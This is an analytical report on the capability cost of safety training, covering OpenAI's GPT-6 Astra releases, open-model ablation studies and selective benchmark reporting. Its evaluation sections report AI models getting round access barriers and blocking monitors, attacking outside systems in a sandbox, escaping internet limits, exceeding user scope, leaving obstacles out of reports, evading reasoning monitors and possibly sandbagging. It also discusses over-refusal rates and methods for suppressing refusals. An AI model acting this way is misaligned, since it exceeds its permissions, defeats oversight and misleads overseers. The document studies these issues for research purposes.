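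## GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra: comparison with the previous model, and cost as delay

When OpenAI launches a model, it mostly compares the model's scores with those of an earlier release. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, decided later that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI describes many changes to training made for safety, but it does not attribute any loss in benchmark scores to them. It has been more open about the time and computing power they required.

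### What a gain over the previous model hides

If general progress adds 6 points to a model's score and a new safety choice in training removes 2, the developer reports a gain of 4 points and no regression.

The previous model normally had safety training too. Write U for the score a model would have had without its safety training and T for its alignment tax, so that its actual score is U − T. Then

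new score − old score = (U_new − U_old) − (T_new − T_old)

Safety training therefore affects the comparison only through the change in the tax. If every model in a series loses 5 points to safety training, the last bracket is zero and each report shows the full general progress, as if safety training had not lowered any scores. A score falls only when the tax grows by more than general progress adds, so a developer whose models improve quickly can lose many points to safety training without reporting a regression.

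### Safety changes in GPT-6 Astra's training

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes to training that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the model on many examples of how the company's rules of conduct apply to real situations. The model also trained against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to learn to resist hidden instructions. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across its training tasks and built stricter rules for users under 18 into post-training. It made the model's refusal boundary adjustable, so the model refuses more requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company improved the reward models that detect unsafe behavior and trained its models to be more honest about their actions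 and limitations.

None of these descriptions includes a score for a version of Astra trained without the change. The usual comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, and most scores rose. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, the HealthBench Professional score rose from 60.5 to 64.7, while the score on an easier version of the test stayed at 95.5. Because the SRE-Bench score rose by 32 points, the comparison would not reveal even a sizable loss from safety training.

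Some of the cyber scores also reflect access that most customers don't have. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that its exploit-writing results were measured under looser restrictions than the default product's. By default, Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks.

OpenAI does report one direct measure of lost helpfulness, how often its models refuse harmless requests. It found that Astra is less likely to refuse them than the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models and also handles harmful requests more safely. Astra may have improved on both because it is more capable and therefore better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It could still refuse more harmless requests than it would have without the new training against attacks.

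### Staying within scope and asking first

Training a model to stay within its authorized scope, or to ask before it acts, could plausibly reduce how much work it finishes. OpenAI built several tests of the intended benefit. In one, where the model meets a barrier such as a denied login while doing office work, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. In another, where a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block 5% of the time and Astra never did.

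Like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's honesty tests for GPT-5, these tests can't detect when a model gives up needlessly, because a model that simply stops work passes. To detect this, OpenAI would need to set tasks with both forbidden and permitted ways forward and count how many the model finishes.

The closest thing to such a test places the models in realistic email, sales and project-management software. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that lists when the model must get the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

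| Rate of misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of this caution in training. The results don't include how many tasks each model completed or how often it stopped to ask. OpenAI could easily measure how the policy affects both, because it can add or remove the policy without retraining the model, but the effect of caution learned in training would be harder to measure.

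The result would also depend on how the test handles the model's questions. If nobody answers, a model that asks for approval fails the task, even though a real user might have replied in seconds. If the test software approves every request immediately, asking appears to add no delay, but a real user might leave the agent waiting for an hour.

The benefit also varies by setting. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly prohibited using it. It often tried to ask for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra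 more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks, the opposite of the ranking in OpenAI's own tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trade-off with persistence

The nearest thing to a stated cost of training a model to stay within scope concerns GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. But it had become worse at staying within the limits users set, and sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

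Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she described the difficulty as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". She gave no figure for the trade-off. Her statement implies that a model trained too hard to respect limits will abandon work it should have finished, and the scope tests above can't detect that failure.

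The episode is weaker evidence of a conflict between persistence and obedience than it may seem. GPT-6.1 Astra became both more persistent and less obedient, as we would expect from such a conflict, but OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression. GPT-6 Astra had just improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both capability and most of OpenAI's scope tests. So the trade-off doesn't seem fixed, and better training can apparently reduce it.

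Shelving a model also removes it from the published series. OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last version available to the public. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the test of multistep professional work, and the reported gain of 5.2 points puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5%. The launch table would show the same gain whatever the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had scored. If its extra persistence had given it a hypothetical score of 67%, OpenAI would have given up 2.5 points by restoring its caution, whereas a score of 62% would mean there was no such loss.

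### GPT-6.2 Astra's gains and its system card

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists a larger gain of 9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line. This gain and the one on Agents' Last Exam came at less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost. They are real improvements for customers, and nothing in them suggests a hidden loss, but they can't rule one out. A 9-point gain could mean that general progress added 9 points and the alignment tax stayed the same, or that general progress added 11 and the tax grew by 2.

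The lower running cost is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the cost of a task fell from $9 to $3, but would have fallen to $2 without the safety training because the model would have checked its permissions less often. The alignment tax would then be 50% in computing power, but the report would show only that the cost fell by two thirds.

If capability rose steadily from model to model, a gain well below the trend would hint that safety training was reducing capability by a growing amount. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In a review of the GPT-6.2 system card, the blogger Zvi finds that the index has too few data points to tell whether the new models are on trend or above it. Even a clear shortfall could have other causes, such as less computing power for training.

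According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar fault, but comparing the new models with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI had corrected it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which makes its alignment scores weaker evidence. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

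OpenAI also found that both models had become easier to jailbreak, meaning that attackers could more easily get forbidden help from them. It responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Zvi says partly mitigated the problem. This adjustment could also lead to more false refusals, especially for security researchers and biologists. OpenAI had each model from before and after the adjustment, with little else changed between versions, so it could have measured this effect by giving both versions the same harmless requests.

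### Regressions with no known cause

Some scores fell. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, recorded a 14-point drop for GPT-6.2 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests models on questions about software projects. No public evidence so far links the drop to safety training.

Chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference if each model answered at least about 100 independent questions, which is enough for significance at the 5% level when scores are near 50%. OpenAI promotes both GPT-6.2 models as using fewer output tokens, so Sol may write shorter answers, which would get lower marks from a grader with a list of points to look for. OpenAI noted the same effect of length on HealthBench and adjusts its scores there. Other possible causes are less thorough searching of the code and a change in the test software. Training for caution could also contribute if it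 made Sol less likely to run commands while it investigates.

A tester could check each explanation. If brevity is the cause, asking Sol for longer answers should restore the score. If caution is the cause, the records should contain refusals, requests for approval or commands that Sol considered and didn't run. Without those records, a tester can only guess whether the 14 points belong in the alignment tax.

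The biology results are just as hard to attribute to a cause. Zvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on OpenAI's high-level tests of biological threats and rose slightly overall on the most demanding ones. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some scores up and some down. Zvi suspects that Astra recognized the tests and performed below its ability, a behavior called sandbagging. The lower scores could also be noise, or an intended loss from training the model to give less help with dangerous subjects. Zvi would like OpenAI to show more curiosity about where scores fell, since the company presumably has some idea why.

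### Delay as a cost

Safety measures can also delay a model's release, a cost Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release. On 20 September, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra then did not go ahead. If GPT-6.2 Astra took its place, users waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the October date OpenAI had planned.

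Delays of this kind may become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training slows its releases, and said it gains confidence in return.

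A benchmark table can't show a delay, because its scores don't depend on when a model was released. A delay can even make the table look better, because a longer gap between releases leaves more time for general progress, which increases the new model's gain over the old one.

GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a gain of about 0.07 points per day. As a rough estimate, an 11-day halt to all progress would reduce the gain by about 0.8 points. This assumes steady progress and is probably too high for this pause, since researchers could do other work while training stopped. A delay can also hurt a business, because a rival that releases a comparable model three weeks earlier may win customers who don't come back.

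Safety measures also use computing power. OpenAI now has automated monitors watch its most capable models during training and testing, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to generate text. With a fixed supply of hardware, that leaves about 83% (1/1.2) for the models themselves. If OpenAI trains for less time as a result, the finished model scores lower, and nobody can separate that effect from the other influences on its scores. OpenAI could instead buy more hardware, which would keep the scores the same and make the cost visible only in its accounts.

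OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, says the company also described the pause in training its most capable models as a competitive cost. OpenAI gave no figures for either claim. It made the second while arguing for common standards that would keep more cautious companies from being at a disadvantage, which gave it a reason to emphasize the burden of caution.

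The pauses are well documented, but how much they delayed the release schedule is much less certain. Much of the delay was spent isolating computers and networks, which earlier investment in security might have made unnecessary. Some research continued in the meantime, and another serious incident caused by an agent could have stopped training for longer. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

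## Independent studies that add or remove safety training in open models

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open model, so outside researchers can attempt some of the comparisons that developers rarely publish. Some add safety training to a finished model and measure how much capability it loses. Others suppress a model's refusals and test whether its capabilities improve. Several studies that add safety training report much larger losses than developers report for their recent models.

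### A thousand refusals for three reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, LIMO and a small relative of DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers had made all three by training the same version of the Qwen assistant to reason at length before answering. This training had made the models less safe. Qwen gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions, while s1.1 did so for 60.4%.

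Huang and colleagues trained each model to imitate 1,000 refusals, going through the set five times. They did this with two sets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the model's reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model thinks about the request at length before refusing. The table gives the results for s1.1 in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
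|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, leaving s1.1 worse at these tests than Qwen. SafeChain halved the harmful answers, and average accuracy fell by 7 points. The 7-point drop is less certain because AIME has only 30 questions and this version of GPQA has 198. Of the three drops after SafeChain, only the one on MATH500 exceeds two standard errors, and only just.

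The other two models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, which is two questions, and LIMO's by eight. LIMO's rate of harmful answers did not fall (29.5% before, 30.5% after). The eight-point drop could be chance, but if it is real, LIMO got worse at science without getting safer, and the extra training itself caused the damage. A control would settle this by training the same models on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning and checking whether accuracy falls as far, but *Safety Tax* reports none.

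### The same refusals in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on examples written by someone else pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. They had a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 rewrite each training example in its own words, then trained it on the results.

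The original DirectRefusal examples lowered the model's average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. The restated examples lowered it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three quarters of the loss. The model gave safe answers 96.3% of the time after the restated examples, compared with 99.5% after the originals. Xie and colleagues then combined the restated examples with a method that trains only a small number of added weights. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average ended at 59.2%, slightly above where it had started.

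So for one model and roughly the same safety gain, the alignment tax on these tests ranged from zero to 39 points. Much of the original training also seems to have been unnecessary for safety. Ten examples raised the share of safe answers to between 88% and 98%, depending on which of three datasets they came from. But even ten examples caused many false refusals, with compliance on XSTest's harmless requests falling from 100% to between 30% and 52%.

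The size of the loss is uncertain even for a fixed training recipe. Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 with the same learning rate and number of passes through the training data. The GPQA score fell to 35.4%, as Huang and colleagues had found, but the MATH500 score fell to 74.4% instead of 48.8%. The two teams graded answers differently, which may explain some of the difference, and random variation in training may explain the rest.

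### Orthogonal gradient projection

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction of change that affects the training goal most. A step that improves safety may also move the weights in a direction that makes the model worse at something else. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun and colleagues, removes that part of the step:

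1. The researchers choose small sets of ordinary examples, in the main experiments one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each.
2. The program computes the gradient for each set. Together these gradients span the directions to protect, described by perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. It computes the safety gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along the protected directions:

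   g̃ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

4. It updates the weights with g̃ instead of g, and recomputes the protected directions every few steps because they shift as the model learns.

If g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then g̃ is (0, 4). The step keeps four fifths of its length and, to a first approximation, no longer affects the protected skill. The approximation gets worse for large steps.

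Sun and colleagues trained two open models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Scores are percentages, and a higher StrongREJECT score means safer responses to harmful requests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary training | With projection | Llama3.1-8B | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
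| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Average of six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Projection avoided 63% of Qwen's capability loss and 77% of Llama's, based on the simple average in the last row. However, Llama was somewhat less safe with projection than without it, and Qwen's MMLU score fell further.

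The headline figure is less useful. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen's "average gain" rose from 34.0% to 42.7%, but this figure averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points, because a rise from 0.5% to 3.0% correct is a huge relative change. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

The method protects the skills that the researchers thought to include. When they trained Qwen only on answer pairs, its SimpleQA score stayed at 1.9% if they protected only helpfulness, but recovered to 3.2% if they protected only truthfulness. Projection also lengthened the imitation stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of the alignment tax becomes extra computing instead of lower scores. Mixing in 10,000 ordinary examples, which is closer to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, took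 over four hours and made the model less safe.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a similar projection in reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and claim that it effectively eliminates the tax on reasoning. They define the tax relative to the model before this training. But the training includes mathematics and programming tasks as well as safety tasks, and practice on the mathematics and programming could hide a loss in reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight tax.

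### Why suppressing refusals doesn't recover the unconstrained model

If safety training had lowered a model's general ability and suppressing its refusals undid that training, its scores on general tests should rise. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) reports scores on seven such tests for six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, before and after suppressing refusals by two methods, retraining the model and editing its weights directly. Scores fell by an average of 13.4% of their original value after retraining and 2.2% after editing.

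Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.3% on MMLU as released, 58.1% after the retraining and 68.2% after the editing. The released model's alignment tax would be −10.2 points if the retrained model were the unconstrained baseline and −0.1 points if the edited model were. The −10.2 figure mostly reflects damage from the retraining.

Even a perfectly clean edit would not recreate the model that would have existed without safety training. Any knowledge the model lost during that training would still be missing, and other cautious behaviors, such as adding warnings or leaving out details, might remain. Without it, the developer might also have spent the training time on something else. The edit often suppresses refusals only partially. One of Halloran's reasoning models refused 81.2% of harmful requests before the edit and 70.6% after it.

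A model with its refusal behavior suppressed is a reasonable baseline for the narrower question of how much a user loses when that behavior affects a harmless request.

### The cost of refusals in six languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B with weight-edited versions of the same models. Each pair answered 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai), and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the edited version won.

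For Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, the capability cost was higher in the other languages than in English, while the differences were smaller for Llama-3.3. Refusals explained most of the pattern on the hardest set of requests, but little of it on the other two sets. When both versions complied, the suppressed version was often judged better because its answer was more complete or easier to act on.

Qwen3's capability cost was higher in English (57.4%) than in Chinese (55.6%), Vietnamese (47.0%), Thai (45.0%) or Arabic (44.1%), which contradicts Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that the cost is consistently higher for non-English users. With 300 pairs per language, the gap between English and Thai is about three standard errors, but the gap between English and Chinese could easily be due to chance. Yoon and colleagues attribute the low figures to safety training having little effect outside English,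 which also leaves non-English users less protected.

Two equally helpful models would each win half the pairs if there were no ties, so a cost of 45% doesn't mean a 45% loss in helpfulness. The released model may even have won more often. The judge could also call a tie, so a language with more ties would show a lower cost for that reason alone. Publishing the released model's win rate next to the cost would remove the ambiguity.

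To check the edited baseline, Yoon and colleagues trained two models from the pretrained Qwen3-8B. Both were trained on 60,000 ordinary instructions, then one got 20,000 more and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. This is a proper ablation, but because both models got the same amount of data, the measured capability cost includes what the second model lost by training on fewer ordinary instructions. The cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in the other four languages tested, which supports the ordering of languages found with the edited Qwen3. But Qwen3 is the exception among the four models, so the check does little to confirm the higher non-English costs in Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3.

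### The angle between safety and a skill

The geometric theory of the alignment tax also describes the best possible trade between safety and a skill. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives it from the angle between their directions in the model's internal activity:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

ΔS is the largest possible gain in safety for a given change ΔC in the skill. α is the angle between the two directions, and B is the total distance training may move the model's activity.

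If B is 1, the model can move the full distance toward safety at 90° without affecting the skill. At 120°, the directions partly oppose each other, so moving straight toward safety gains 1 in safety and loses 0.5 in skill. The model could instead keep the skill intact and gain sin 120°, or 0.87, giving up 13% of the safety gain. At 150°, keeping the skill intact would give up half the safety gain. Below 90°, moving toward safety also improves the skill. Gradient projection makes this kind of trade, but with directions in the weights instead of the activity.

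Young divides the overlap into two parts. One comes from the tasks themselves, because persuasive and manipulative writing both require modeling what the reader believes, so no amount of scale would fully separate them. The other arises because a network must pack many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. This part should shrink as models get larger.

Young ran no experiments, and the main predictions are still open:

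- **Losses are predictable before training.** Researchers could measure the angles first, then check which skills fall. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured them.
- **Some losses shrink with size and others level off.** There is partial evidence here, and it is mixed. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw the tax disappear in larger models in 2022. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both sizes of s1.1, the average loss was 47 points at 7 billion parameters and 26 at 32 billion. But in Sun and colleagues' imitation training, the loss on IFEval was 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.
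- **Protecting a skill can ease a conflict between two safety aims.** This would happen if the aims pull the skill in opposite directions. Young derives the result but does not test it.

Young also cites *Safety Tax* as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but Huang and colleagues tested only reasoning, so their results can't show that. With the restated examples, the loss fell from 39 points to 9, although the safety aim and the skills were the same in both runs. The angle alone therefore can't predict how much a given training run loses. This doesn't refute the theory, because the formula describes the best possible trade, and the original training may have fallen far short of it.

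### Comparison with developers' reports

Part of the difference from developers' results probably comes from the training itself. Huang and colleagues trained only on refusals in the final stage, so no later training could restore lost capability. DeepSeek's own final stage for R1 used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, and Huang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. OpenAI similarly mixed capability tasks into GPT-5-Mini's safety training. Most of the models in these studies are also much smaller than a frontier model.

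The researchers' incentives may also push the figures up. A paper proposing a remedy looks better when ordinary training does badly, so researchers have little reason to tune the ordinary version carefully.

Developers may also find a smaller cost because of the tests they choose. After ordinary safety training in Sun and colleagues' experiment, MMLU scores fell by one or two points, while IFEval scores fell by 12 points on Qwen and 24 on Llama. A developer who published only the MMLU score would have reported almost no cost for the same training. Researchers in general also seldom report chance error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

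These studies are good evidence that safety training can seriously damage other skills and that the recipe largely determines how much, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the loss in a frontier model. One result went from 39 points to zero when the researchers reworded the examples and updated fewer weights, so it can't be extrapolated to a larger model. Like the paired experiments with filtered pretraining data, these studies are done at a small scale so that they can be controlled. Most also omit any loss from earlier safety training, as does OpenAI's table for GPT-5-Mini. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 because they would need the weights.

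## Selective reporting and the reading of a cost near zero

Outside researchers have measured capability losses of up to 39 points from safety training, while most developers report small losses or none. Developers may be better at this kind of training. A reported loss near zero can also result from leaving out unfavorable results or using tests too weak to detect a loss.

The table compares the main cases from developers' own reports. The fourth column shows whether the developer gave a standard error or margin for the scores.

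| Safety-motivated choice | Baseline | Cost measured | Uncertainty given | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training on human feedback | Pretrained GPT-3 | Losses in reading and translation, partly repaired | None | The effect of teaching restraint, which the training barely included |
| GPT-4: all post-training | Pretrained GPT-4 | None on exams, but worse calibration | None | Essays and other free-response questions |
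| Llama 2: added safety data | Same training without safety data | Flat helpfulness, but 12 points more false refusals on borderline prompts | None | Mathematics and programming scores |
| GPT-5: safe-completion training | Same training with refusals | Helpfulness rose | Standard errors, probably too small | A version with no safety training |
| GPT-5-Mini: instruction hierarchy | GPT-5-Mini before the extra training | 5 and 6 points on two chat measures, almost none elsewhere | None | The same extra training without the safety tasks |
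| Anthropic's filtered models: weapons text removed | Same training on unfiltered data | No significant drop on harmless tests | Margins of 0.4 points on the weapons test | Exact model size and share of data removed |
| Claude Opus 4.8: business training removed | Opus 4.7 | 27% or 73% less money in a simulated business | None | Opus 4.8 with the business training |
| Claude Opus 5: no deliberate cyber training | Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Weaker exploits, as intended | None for any unintended loss | Opus 5 with cyber training |
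| Claude Fable 5.1: stricter safeguards | Same weights, looser safeguards | 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points | Number of interventions on that test |
| GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra: many changes | Previous release | Delays and roughly 20% extra computing power for monitoring | None | A version without the changes |

Llama 2 and the filtered models are the only cases in which a developer trained a matching model from the start of the relevant stage without the safety choice. Neither experiment included long agentic tasks, where excess caution would probably do the most damage.

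### Documented selection and missing data

Most of the omissions in the table are experiments that no developer is known to have run, so calling them selective reporting would be unfair. To establish selective reporting, a critic has to show that the developer had a less favorable result and either dropped it or gave it less prominence.

Three of the cases meet this standard, though only mildly. OpenAI put the heading "No capability regressions" above a table in which two scores fell. In its public summary of safe-completion training, it charted o3 against GPT-5 Thinking, although its researchers had a controlled comparison in which safety on malicious requests hardly changed. Anthropic's summary of Andon Labs' tests of Opus 4.8 left out the price-fixing that Andon Labs had found. These choices can be documented because the less favorable result was public elsewhere each time. Outsiders would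 not know about a developer that kept an unfavorable result private, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common selective reporting is.

Developers sometimes have the data but publish only a summary. Zvi notes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran its tests for the most dangerous capabilities on Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave few details of the results. Google chose to withhold the numbers, but there is no sign that they were worse than the summary suggested.

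A whole report can also be missing. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reports that Google released a leading model without a model card, its usual short report on a model's testing and limits. The company had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still hadn't appeared. The delay left readers without data, but it is not evidence that Google was hiding a loss of capability.

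### FAR.AI's review of results before and after mitigation

The most systematic evidence on what developers omit comes from *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They searched the published safety tests of six developers for two kinds of results on dangerous capabilities. Tests before mitigation use a model that refuses nothing to estimate the harm it could do if someone got around its safeguards. Tests after mitigation use the restricted model to check whether the safeguards work.

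Only OpenAI had published test results from both before and after safety mitigation, in its system card for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but gave no results after mitigation. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 after mitigation but not before, and it said refusals had become more frequent but didn't give a rate. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1 and weapons of mass destruction, and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba had published a brief test of Qwen2 after mitigation, and the model card for DeepSeek-V3 included no safety tests. Outside evaluators mostly tested models after mitigation, possibly because they couldn't get access to any others.

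*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, shows how one of the two results can mislead without the other. The researchers had no unrestricted models, so they used a multiple-choice chemistry test as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then rewrote its questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on the test, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the test. A reader who saw only the compliance rates would think o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were equally safe, although o1 would be more dangerous if an attacker removed its safeguards.

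This review dates from early 2025 and concerns dangerous capabilities, so it can't show how often developers measure the alignment tax on ordinary work. But a developer that has built a low-refusal version of a model for weapons tests could measure part of that tax with little extra work, by also running programming and office tasks on it and comparing the scores with the restricted version's. Bowen and colleagues expect the low-refusal version to be at least as capable as the restricted one on uncontroversial subjects. This is part of their definition, and nobody can check it for a particular model unless the developer publishes both versions' scores on ordinary tasks.

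### The comparison models in Gemini 4 Argon's safety report

Zvi makes a more specific charge of selection against Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose 217 pages he reviewed. He says Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always wins. He considers the results on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily) the clearest case.

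Google changes the comparison model even within the executive summary. According to Zvi, it reports that Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at not producing forbidden content. After the prompt injection results, it writes that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests". This doesn't show why Google switched models. For each measure, the charge of selective reporting depends on whether the model Google left out did better than Argon.

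Google could have had innocent reasons to compare Argon with both models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer in purpose, because Argon replaces the Pro line at the top of Google's range, while 3.8 Flash is more recent. Google had also used two comparison models before Argon. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares that model with Gemini 3.7 Flash on content safety, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the results of wider testing by human specialists.

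Even without bad intent, a free choice between two comparison models makes a new model look better. Suppose Argon has an 80% chance of beating each older model on a given measure, and the two results are independent. It then has a 96% chance of beating at least one of them:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Over ten such measures, the chance of winning every comparison with one fixed model is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If Google could choose the weaker model each time, the chance would be 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. A model that is usually better could therefore easily appear better on every measure. Google could answer the charge with a table of all three models' scores on every measure.

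Zvi's charge is about safety results, but a developer could hide a lost skill the same way, by comparing the new model with whichever older model was worse at that skill.

### Why developers leave results out

Cost explains many of the missing experiments. Even a small ablation takes researchers and computing power away from improving the product.

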